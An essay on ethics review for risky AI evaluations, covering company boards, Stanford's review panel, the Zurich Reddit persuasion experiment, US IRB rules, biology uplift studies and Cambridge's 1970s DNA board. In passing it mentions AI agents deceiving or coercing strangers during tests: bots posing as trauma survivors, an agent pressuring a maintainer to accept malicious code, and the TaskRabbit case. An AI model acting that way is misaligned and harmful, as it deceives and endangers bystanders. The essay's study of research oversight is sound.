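OpenAI and Anthropic both involve their directors in safety decisions. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and advised ARC Evals, was joining its board. The board's chair said Christiano would strengthen the work of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Anthropic had no equivalent committee in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave Anthropic 25% on whether a committee of directors oversees all decisions involving risk. Under the policy it graded, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they share their decision with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the directors.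 This gives both groups a chance to object, but does not require their consent. Anthropic also commits to having a third party check, about once a year, whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

These arrangements are mainly for decisions about releasing models. A partner's cyber test on an existing model, such as those in which Claude attacked real companies, would not normally reach the directors until something had gone wrong. Directors also owe duties to the company and have little time to read plans for individual tests. They are better placed to require the company to have an ethics committee than to act as one.

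### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A panel at Stanford University reviews grant applications to a large AI institute there. It has real power without a law because the institute does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year.

Applicants submit a proposal and a short statement describing the project's most important risks to society, to groups within society and to the world, and how the project's design will reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps universities keep students from dropping out. The system might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. The applicants could respond by recruiting a colleague who studies marginalised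 students and by testing whether the system works for different groups.

The funding programme first judges the proposals' scientific merit, and the panel then reads the ones the programme wants to fund. The panel can approve a proposal, return it with comments, or ask for a conversation. It rarely rejects one. The panel and the researchers may go through several rounds of comments before the panel sends its recommendation to the programme. The aim is to find reasonable ways to reduce harm, since Bernstein and colleagues think that removing every harm is often impossible.

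The panel consists of academics from fields including anthropology, computer science, history, medicine and philosophy. A historian might count as a lay member when the panel reviews an AI project, but she is still a professor deciding whether another professor gets a grant, and she probably shares many of the applicant's assumptions about the value of research. No member's role is to speak for bystanders outside the university.

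In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for at least one round of changes or discussion on all the large proposals and on 29% of the smaller seed grants. In the reviews of 35 seed grants, the most common concerns were harm to minority groups, whether a wide range of affected people were involved, poor representation in data, and dual use, meaning that someone could use the research to cause harm. Dual use is the concern most relevant to risky AI evaluations.

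Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. In interviews conducted by people outside the panel and the funding programme, researchers asked for more guidance on thinking through ethical problems. These results are encouraging for the first year of a new process, because researchers often resent ethics review, but they do not establish that the projects became less harmful. Researchers who hope for another grant also have a reason to speak well of its conditions. Writing the statement may also account for some of the review's reported influence, since most seed grants passed without a second round.

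Bernstein and colleagues built the Stanford process to cover harms that American IRBs usually leave out, and took inspiration from an ethics programme that Microsoft Research had run since 2013. They see the lack of a legal mandate as an advantage because the panel could change its procedures as it learned. An IRB must follow complicated regulations, which can lead an institution to care more about paperwork than ethics. This is a serious argument for starting with voluntary review, and a law would need to leave reviewers some of the same freedom.

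The Stanford panel also meets before the researchers have settled their methods. This makes it easier to change a project, but it suits tests of AI agents less well, because a team that applies for a grant in January might not know which model it will be testing in October. After the first approval, Stanford planned to review each project once a year, as part of the researchers' annual grant reports, but the AISI case suggests that a year is too long to wait.

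Funders can impose an ethics review only on organizations that need their money. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their own tests, so no funder could require one of them. METR depends on donations, and the foundations that support it could require a review before paying for a risky evaluation. Governments could do the same with the safety research they fund. A developer could also refuse to give outside evaluators a helpful-only model until a committee had approved their plans, although it might then be tempted to use the review to keep critics out.

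### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used bots to post more than a thousand AI-written comments without telling the forum's users, its moderators or Reddit. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as, among others, a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the researchers found that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans at persuading people.

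Unlike the cyber tests of 2026, this experiment went beforehand to an ethics committee, that of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The committee's rules, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), come from the faculty's own assembly. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that in April 2024 the committee received an application for a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The project consisted of four studies, and according to Swissinfo only the one on online forums involved AI bots.

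The committee recognised that this study was unusual and called it "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, listed three pieces of advice that it gave the researchers:

- They should justify their approach better.
- They should inform participants as much as possible.
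- They should comply fully with the platform's rules.

The spokesperson added that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding", and that the researchers are responsible for their own work. The committee therefore could not have stopped the study. The researchers ran it without informing the participants and broke the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025) concludes that they did not follow the recommendations.

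The committee's wording gave the researchers some discretion over consent. A researcher could claim that it was not "possible" to inform anyone, because people argue differently when they suspect that their opponent is a machine, and any warning would therefore have spoiled the experiment. The advice about the platform's rules had no such qualification. If that advice had been a condition of approval, the study could not have run as it did.

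The university afterwards stood by its approval of the study but also warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Both can make sense if "approval" meant only that the committee had given its opinion. But a Reddit user who heard that a university had approved the experiment would reasonably think someone had checked it and allowed it.

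Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that in reviewing the application she would first have asked whether the study exposed people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life. Researchers can sometimes proceed without consent, but only if no other method would answer the question and the knowledge seems worth it. They must then tell the participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask for consent, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required permission from the moderators, whom she compared to the administration of a school where researchers want to work.

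Hurst said that a bot pretending to be a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that she might not have foreseen the AI doing this. As with AISI's agents, a committee could not have listed in advance everything the model might do. But it could have asked to see sample comments, or forbidden the bots to claim personal experiences and required somebody to stop the study if one did.

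Swiss law makes ethics review compulsory for some research. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), its guide for applicants, explains that the Human Research Act covers projects that seek general knowledge about human diseases or about the structure and function of the human body. Coverage depends on the aim of the research rather than its methods, although a study that takes blood or saliva almost always falls under the act. An experiment on political persuasion has neither aim, so its participants may not have the protection of a statutory review, even if they discuss a sexual assault with a bot posing as a fellow survivor.

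After the experiment became public, the university formally warned the principal investigator and Reddit made formal legal demands. 404 Media reports that the researchers also decided not to publish their results. That may have been the right decision, but it meant that users had been put at risk for findings that would contribute much less to science than the committee had presumably expected. A refusal by the committee in April 2024 would have prevented both the risks to users and the consequences for the researchers.

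The university promised that its ethics committees would review studies more strictly. According to Research Live, it also said that researchers would coordinate with a platform's communities before running experiments there. That coordination would have addressed Hurst's objection about the moderators. Stricter review does not by itself make the committee's advice binding, and the university does not appear to have announced that the advice would become binding.

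The University of Zurich's guidance *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (September 2025) tells researchers to apply before they begin, because the committee cannot register a study retroactively. It also says they should return to the committee if a change to the project raises a new ethical concern on its checklist. These rules may be older than the Reddit affair.

The faculty still relies on researchers to decide which studies the committee sees. Its 2026 form, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit*, is a self-assessment checklist. The person responsible for the study fills it in before collecting any data and then decides whether to apply to the committee.

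## United States: the law on research with human subjects

In the United States, federal law requires ethics review for much of the research that the government funds, conducts or regulates. An institutional review board (IRB) can stop a study, which the Zurich committee could not. But its job is to protect research subjects, so it does little to protect bystanders. An AI company that spends only its own money can also usually avoid IRB review.

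### How review became compulsory

In 1966 the US Public Health Service issued rules requiring ethics review of all the outside research it supported, according to Fordham University's *IRB History*. Six years later the public learned of the service's own syphilis study. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which led to the Belmont Report and made review by an institutional review board (IRB) a condition of federal health funding. That condition remains in the current statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 289a–1*, under which the health secretary may not fund research subject to IRB review unless a majority of the board has recommended it.

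In 1991 several federal agencies adopted the same regulations on research with human subjects, which are therefore known as the Common Rule. A revised version took effect in January 2019. The rule also covers the Central Intelligence Agency. HHS, the federal health department, notes that a 1995 executive order required the agency to comply with the department's regulations.

The Common Rule applies to research with human subjects that a participating agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Regulation matters most in medicine. A drug company testing a new pill needs IRB approval even if it pays for the whole trial, because the Food and Drug Administration regulates such trials. No federal agency appears to regulate tests of AI models in that way. If an AI company recruited 500 volunteers for an uplift study at its own expense, federal law would generally not require IRB approval,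 though state law could.

Many universities send privately funded studies to an IRB anyway. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025), a critique of IRBs by three academics and a psychiatrist, stresses that this is the university's choice. The government lets each institution decide whether to apply the federal rules to research without federal money, and by 2006 at least 174 had opted out.

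Publishers can also apply some pressure. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has a checklist that asks authors whether they obtained IRB approval for research with human subjects. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well AI agents plan experiments, two unpaid labmates assessed some of the models' output. The researchers answered that the question did not apply, explaining that they had considered formal review unnecessary. They were probably right, since reading model output poses little risk, but they made that decision about their own study.

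### What an IRB has to decide

Two definitions in the Common Rule largely determine whether a project needs review (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*).

Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and it can include testing and evaluation. A company that tests a model only to decide whether to release it could argue that it is studying one product rather than seeking general knowledge. That argument is weaker if the company publishes the results as a scientific paper. The definition excludes authorised operational activities in support of national security, and an agency might classify some of its own hacking tests as such activities.

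A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information in one of two ways. The investigator may intervene in the person's life or interact with them and study the results, or may use private information that identifies the person, such as a medical record.

Some studies with human subjects are exempt, including surveys, aptitude tests, and brief, harmless exercises such as solving puzzles, as long as the data could not embarrass or endanger the participants or an IRB has checked the privacy arrangements. If a study poses no more risk than daily life or a routine medical examination, and belongs to a type on a government list, a single experienced reviewer can approve it, but only a meeting of the board can refuse it.

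To approve any other study, the board must find that it meets seven criteria:

1. The researchers have minimised the risks to subjects.
2. Those risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
3. The selection of subjects is fair.
4. The researchers will seek informed consent.
5. They will document it, unless the board excuses them.
6. Where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep subjects safe.
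7. Where appropriate, they will protect subjects' privacy.

None of the seven criteria mentions bystanders. Under the second, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when assessing risks. The example in the text is an effect on public policy. This instruction is presumably meant to stop a board from blocking a study of prison sentences, for example, because its members dislike what politicians might do with the findings.

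This makes the comparison lopsided for dangerous-capability research. Suppose a team wants to find out whether a chatbot can teach amateurs to grow viruses. The IRB may count the importance of the answer in the study's favour, but may not count against it the chance that somebody will eventually use the answer to do harm. Stanford created its panel partly in response to this gap.

An IRB can refuse a study within its remit or demand changes, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a refusal. Researchers must get approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can send somebody to observe them. It can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or that has caused subjects unexpected serious harm.

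### Who sits on an IRB

An IRB must have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with nonscientific matters. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no close relative affiliated with it. A member with a conflicting interest in a project cannot take part in reviewing it. Outside experts may advise the board but not vote.

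These requirements do not use the word "lay". A university could fill the nonscientist's seat with its own lawyer and the unaffiliated seat with a chemist from a nearby college. That board would comply even if no member was both a nonscientist and unaffiliated with the university. One person, such as a local priest, could also meet both requirements, leaving the other four seats for the university's own scientists.

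A board can meet only if a majority of its members attend, including at least one nonscientist, and it can approve a study only with the votes of a majority of those present. On a five-member board, three members can therefore meet, and two of them can approve a study even if the nonscientist votes against it. The unaffiliated member need not attend, which is strange if the seat exists to keep an institution from judging its own work in private. Most research on whether such members change decisions was done in countries that reserve seats for lay people.

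### An uplift study with paid novices

An uplift study easily fits the definition of human-subjects research because its data are what people manage to do. The largest public example in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers paid 153 people with little laboratory experience to attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers off.

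The models made little difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two private philanthropic funders paid for the study, so the Common Rule probably did not require a review. The researchers got one anyway from Advarra, a company that reviews studies for a fee, which approved the protocol and every amendment. Much of the design is what an IRB would look for. Participants gave written consent and could leave without losing pay for the time they had worked. The cells tested negative for human pathogens, the virus made in the study was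 harmless, and the tasks did not together form a procedure for making anything dangerous.

The approved trial also allowed for new models, and participants got access to GPT-5 partway through, when OpenAI released it in August. That made the study more realistic, but the AISI tests of 2026 showed the danger of letting an approval carry over to a stronger model. In this trial, the harmless materials limited what could go wrong in the laboratory, regardless of the model's capabilities.

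The researchers took the question of whether to publish to a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board. In effect, the researchers had to set up a second committee to consider the harm that an IRB is told to leave out, and no law set rules for who could sit on it.

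Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran a comparable study entirely on computers (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Fifty-seven novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

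The ethics section of that paper deals with participants' privacy and the confidentiality of the questions. It does not mention an IRB, though one may have been involved. A board would have had reason to discuss both the participants and the tasks. Most of the people who did the written tasks were hourly staff, who may find it harder than strangers to turn down a study, and one task concerned a protocol for constructing a novel biological agent. Zhang and colleagues justified publication themselves, arguing that hiding the result would hinder the development of better safeguards and that they had left out operational details.

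Even with federal money, a shorter study of this kind might be exempt. If adults agree to spend an hour answering virology questions with a chatbot's help, and nobody records their names, the exercise is much like solving the puzzles mentioned in the exemption. The participants are unlikely to be harmed, but other people could be if a participant remembers something useful or a reader learns which model to ask. The secretive study of sixty biology students described earlier would not qualify, because the exemption excludes deception unless participants have agreed to be misled.

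### A cyber test whose agent contacts a stranger

Suppose an American university had used a federal grant to run AISI's test of July 2026, in which an agent pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code. An IRB would normally want to know about such treatment, but the maintainer was probably not a human subject, because the evaluators were collecting information about the agent. They did not design the test to learn how a maintainer responds to pressure, and their plan did not involve contacting one. The university would have had no reason to apply to its IRB, and the IRB would have had no authority over the runs.

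The answer changes if the evaluators intend the contact, as when a team tests whether an agent can talk real receptionists into resetting passwords. The receptionists are subjects because their responses are the data. The team would need their consent or the board's permission to proceed without it, and the board could reasonably ask the team to use actors instead. The law would also have covered the Zurich experiment on Reddit if an American university had run it with federal money, because the researchers manipulated what users saw and measured whether they changed their minds.

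The TaskRabbit worker in the GPT-4 test is a borderline case. The evaluators wanted to know what the model could do, but they could only find out by seeing whether a person believed the model. A cautious evaluator would treat the worker as a subject, though a less cautious one could argue that the worker was just part of the test's setting. The rule describes interaction as communication between an investigator and a subject, and it doesn't settle whether an AI model's message counts as the investigator's.

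Under the IRB system, institutions must promptly report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others", which could include a bystander. But this duty applies only to research that the Common Rule covers. Evaluators would therefore have to report a bystander's injury only if their test also involved a volunteer.

### A test with no people in it

Suppose researchers copy the control software of a water plant onto isolated computers and measure how often an AI agent can break into it. They plan to publish the success rates and the prompts that worked best. No living person supplies any data, so the test has no human subjects and doesn't need IRB approval, regardless of who funds it. But someone who reads the paper might be able to attack a real plant.

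Adding human subjects to the evaluation would not help much. If the team recruited ten engineers to compete against the agent, an IRB would review how the team treated the engineers. The criterion concerns risks to subjects, so it would still exclude people who drink the water, although a member worried about them could argue that an attack a week after publication is not a "long-range" effect.

| Test | Human subjects? | Is review compulsory with federal funding? | Is it compulsory if a company pays? |
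|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study with paid novices | Yes | Yes, unless exempt | Generally not |
| Cyber test with unplanned contact | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Cyber test that deliberately deceives strangers | Yes | Yes | Generally not |
| Test without people but with hazardous results | No | No | No |

Federal agencies could close part of this gap without a new act of Congress. The head of an agency may apply some or all of the Common Rule to research that the agency conducts, funds or regulates, even if the rule would not otherwise cover it. An agency that paid for the water-plant test could therefore require IRB review. It would also need to supply new criteria, because the existing seven are meant to protect human subjects and the test has none.

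### Delay and cost

Critics say that IRBs delay valuable research and protect few people. The best-known statement of this criticism is *From Oversight to Overkill*, a book by Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer who served on Stanford's IRB. A long review on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports the book's main figures. Running the country's IRBs costs about $100 million a year, and delays and compliance add about $1.5 billion to the cost of studies. Whitney could find only five people in 25 years who had died unexpectedly as a result of research, though there were doubtless others.

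Whitney's most striking example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and another drug for heart attacks in 16 countries during the 1980s. British doctors could use common sense about how to ask for consent. Harvard's IRB required a four-page form that listed risks such as the taste of the aspirin, and patients had to read it while having a heart attack. Relative to population, the United States recruited patients a hundred times more slowly than Britain. The treatment almost halved deaths, and Whitney attributes about 6,000 deaths to the resulting six-month delay. That number assumes doctors would have adopted the treatment six months sooner, but even far fewer deaths would outweigh the discomfort of a short consent form.

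Alexander guesses that research delays from IRBs kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. He calls this a low-confidence estimate, and it deserves little weight. He extrapolates from a few cases, including an Australian analysis that attributed 60 deaths a year to delays in cancer trials, and from the vaccine trials that he thinks IRBs prevented during the Covid pandemic.

The federal regulator caused some of the worst delays in Whitney's book after an IRB had approved the research. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University asked nurses in Michigan hospitals to remind doctors to follow a safety checklist. His IRB had let the study avoid certain privacy rules. The regulator disagreed, halted the work and demanded consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, although most of the patients were unconscious. It relented after bad publicity, and the study went on to save about 1,500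 lives.

Fear of the regulator also changed the IRBs. From the late 1990s, officials suspended or otherwise penalised research at about a dozen leading institutions. They penalised Duke University because its IRB had not properly documented whether it had a quorum. Institutions responded by hiring administrators. The staff of Northwestern University's IRB grew from two people to 45 by 2007. If a law on AI tests punished committees for faulty paperwork but not for needless delay, the committees would probably change in the same way.

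For AI, a delay of a few months can make a result obsolete. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large uplift study already takes months to plan, run and analyse, while models improve from week to week. A clinical researcher responding to the review, in a collection of readers' comments on Astral Codex Ten, said that starting a study takes about three months with a commercial IRB such as Advarra and six or more with a university's own. This is one person's experience, but the explanation is plausible: a small research site can take its business elsewhere if a commercial board is slow, though it could also do so if the board is strict.

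### Consistency between committees

In a 2001 study in Science, Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested whether the American committees that review research on animals reach consistent decisions. Fifty committees from randomly selected universities and colleges each supplied three protocols they had recently reviewed, and a second committee then reviewed each of the 150 protocols afresh. The two committees reached different decisions on roughly four-fifths of the protocols, and they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Not every disagreement was between approval and refusal, because a committee can also send a protocol back for changes.

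This evidence is worrying, but it concerns animal research. Human-subjects boards follow different criteria, and the second committee in each pair lacked the first one's knowledge of the laboratory and its staff. The experiment also can't show which committee was right. It does suggest that requiring review by law does not guarantee that different committees will give an applicant the same answer. Committees reviewing AI evaluations might well disagree even more, because there are no agreed standards yet for an acceptable cyber test.

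A committee's standards may also drift. Morris and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Levari and others, who gave mock IRBs invented proposals to review. As unethical proposals became rarer, the reviewers kept flagging about the same percentage of proposals, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical. Real board members may behave differently, but if AI companies learned to submit safer tests, a board might find new faults in them instead of approving more.

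### The critics' remedies and the defenders' reply

Morris and colleagues support the Belmont Report and want to keep IRBs, but think the boards now try to remove all risk. They give mostly small, exasperating examples. One of the group, a neurobiologist, wanted to test the nerves of students struck by lightning on a hiking trip, but never got approval in the limited time they would be on campus. Another planned to be a subject in his own brain-imaging experiment, and his IRB asked how he would obtain consent from himself.

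They propose ten principles that would, among other things, require an IRB to finish a review quickly, with three weeks as the suggested standard, and to justify each demand by citing one of the Belmont principles. The IRB would not interfere with practices below a set threshold of risk or reopen scientific questions that other experts had already reviewed. They also want a "science advocate" at every meeting to argue for the value of the research. Whitney's own proposals, as Astral Codex Ten reports them, include shorter consent forms, less federal interference and a right of appeal.

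Several of these ideas would suit AI tests. A deadline would make it harder for a committee to block a study by failing to act on it, and an advocate could remind members of the harm that comes from not testing. But the proposal by Morris and colleagues that IRBs record their deliberations and open them to the public would suit AI tests badly. A public discussion of how to get a model to help with a virus could itself be hazardous, so a committee on risky AI evaluations would have to be accountable in some other way.

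Defenders of IRBs can reply that their successes are mostly invisible. When a board refuses a dangerous experiment, nobody is hurt and no newspaper reports it. A researcher who expects a review may also drop a bad idea before writing it down. Whitney concedes part of this. Responding to the review of his book, he called IRB performance "a largely data-free zone", because no national database records which proposals boards refuse or why. He found five deaths, but neither he nor his opponents can show how many there would have been without IRBs.

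Other readers whose comments Astral Codex Ten published had better experiences than Whitney's scientists. One medical researcher, who has a project before some IRB about once a month, had never had a study refused or substantially changed. The researcher always thought about consent while designing a study, and had always received permission to skip it for harmless ones. A person who used to do small online tasks for a living on Amazon's Mechanical Turk valued IRBs because they helped when academics refused to pay for completed work. Amazon would not intervene, but mentioning the academic's IRB often settled the matter. Crowdworkers who test AI models for a private company may have no comparable body to complain to.

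The history of the syphilis study also supports outside review. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, heard about the study and tried to get it stopped. The responsible board listened to him but saw no problem except the risk of bad publicity. He complained for six years before a reporter exposed the study. The researchers had been fairly open with their colleagues throughout, and the study continued mainly because too few of the people who knew about it thought it was wrong.

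The critics are most convincing about low-risk research, such as questionnaires, checklists and a replacement scanner. The 2019 version of the Common Rule already exempts some of this research and no longer requires yearly reviews for much of the rest. An experiment that puts 153 novices in a laboratory and gives about half of them AI models with the safety classifiers turned off is not low-risk. Its organisers chose to have an IRB review it, though they probably did not have to.

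## Citizens and biosafety committees: recombinant DNA research since 1976

An IRB protects the people taking part in a study. In the United States, biosafety committees also review the work of biologists, and they consider people outside the study, such as a laboratory's neighbours. These committees date from the 1970s, when scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by combining genes from different organisms. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also asked a board of residents whether the research should go ahead at all.

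### Harvard's laboratory

In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments that they thought might be hazardous. The following year, scientists, journalists and lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to work out how the research could proceed. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on those discussions. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they could contain organisms. They also relied on biological containment, which means putting the new genes into bacteria or viruses that are unlikely to spread to people.

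Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) recounts that the university advertised a public meeting about the laboratory in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and that few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan. In June 1976 a Boston Phoenix cover story brought the dispute to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had clashed with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

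Vellucci called hearings and asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the work were done in Brookline, where the dean lived, and the dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the building's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. According to Cambridge Day (2026), scientists who were asked whether there was zero risk answered in probabilities, and their answers were poorly received. Some residents also took the scientists' willingness to pause the research as an admission of guilt.

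The NIH guidelines left scientists to manage the hazard. Vellucci and the council treated it as a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad legal powers. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes as covering P3 and P4 experiments. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

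### A board of nine residents

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists. They were the people who disagreed about the hazard, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He therefore approached residents from different parts of the city. Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists all nine:

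- the city's commissioner of health and hospitals
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former councillor who had chaired a committee on health and hospitals
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- an academic who helped to run a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University

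Sullivan called the board's members laymen. None of them did biological research, though the doctor and the nurse would not count as lay on a British committee reviewing a clinical trial. According to Scheffler, the academic, Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People, so at least one member probably did not start out neutral.

The board could ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans, and could hire scientific consultants if Sullivan agreed. He gave the board two months, but it took more than four, usually meeting twice a week. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Members thought of themselves as a citizens' court. They cross-examined experts from both sides and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt"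 that the research was safe for the city.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. It left aside the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering, which it considered outside its remit. This made its task easier, because evidence can help people agree on whether bacteria can escape from a building, while nine residents might never have agreed on whether scientists should redesign living things.

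### The ordinance of 1977

On 7 February the council turned the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. Vellucci first tried to ban the research completely, and joined the majority when that failed, as Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required anyone doing such experiments in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, and added several rules:

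- P3 experiments had to use an especially weak host organism, at a standard known as EK2.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train laboratory staff, and try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies.
- Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include a representative of the technicians and at least one community representative with no ties to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board would approve.
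- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.

The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. If NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment than in 1976, the city's committee still had to review and approve it. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

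These rules applied regardless of who funded the research, whereas private companies without federal grants did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council revived the dormant review board in 1980 to consider commercial production.

### Could lay people judge the hazard?

According to Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, the board impressed both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it. Wald praised the board's "sober judgement". The board's conclusion has held up well. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis anywhere has been linked to recombinant DNA research in the fifty years since.

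The board thought its members' distance from science had helped. It reported that an "empathy factor" (concern that the universities would lose funds or that good researchers would leave) had never entered its deliberations, a claim that Stanford's panel of professors could not easily have made.

Meselson had one technical reservation. He thought the board's rules for P3 experiments would have made even P4 experiments safe, and he did not believe any of the 12 other sites with NIH money had to use EK2 hosts in P3 laboratories. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, who by then chaired the board, replied that NIH might move some experiments from P4 down to P3, and that the precaution put little burden on researchers. His answer shows that he understood the system. He and Meselson disagreed about how large a safety margin to demand. That is partly a question of values, and residents had as much right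 to answer it as biochemists did.

Hayes also said that the extra safeguards came from other groups' reports. The EK2 rule, for example, came from a University of Michigan study. The case is therefore good evidence that lay people can choose sensibly among experts' proposals, but weak evidence that they can find a hazard the experts have missed. Cambridge Day adds that the scientists who favoured the research had both the better data and the more polished argument. A board that heard a polished argument based on bad data might have done worse. The board also spent 100 hours on this one question, which few standing committees could do.

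Historians disagree about how much the episode mattered. Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy, thought the national trend towards leaving oversight to scientists soon overtook the local debates. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, looks to Cambridge as an alternative to Asilomar, which scholars have criticised as insular self-regulation. Scheffler stresses the commercial effects. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules, and companies had come to see local regulation as an advantage because it made public opposition more predictable.

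Biogen faced public opposition in June 1982, when a technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink at its Cambridge laboratory. The company was then negotiating to grow bacteria at 100 times the scale the city allowed. It insisted that the organism was not dangerous, but its president still took water samples from the sewers. Biogen nevertheless opened a facility in the city the following year, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Strict local review did not drive the industry out, but the number of companies is not evidence that it attracted them, because many would have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT.

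### Institutional biosafety committees

NIH's guidelines used to require institutions to have their own biohazards committees and now require them to have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 1,362 registered IBCs. Each has at least five members, who together must have the relevant scientific expertise. At least two must have no affiliation with the institution, whereas an IRB needs only one such member.

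NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft of new rules, keeps the two unaffiliated seats to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. It does not require the two members to live nearby or to lack scientific training. A university could fill both seats with microbiologists from other universities, who might be good at judging containment but would not be the kind of residents Sullivan had in mind. The draft also lets the institution make the appointments itself, whereas the 1977 ordinance gave the city a say in choosing the community's representative.

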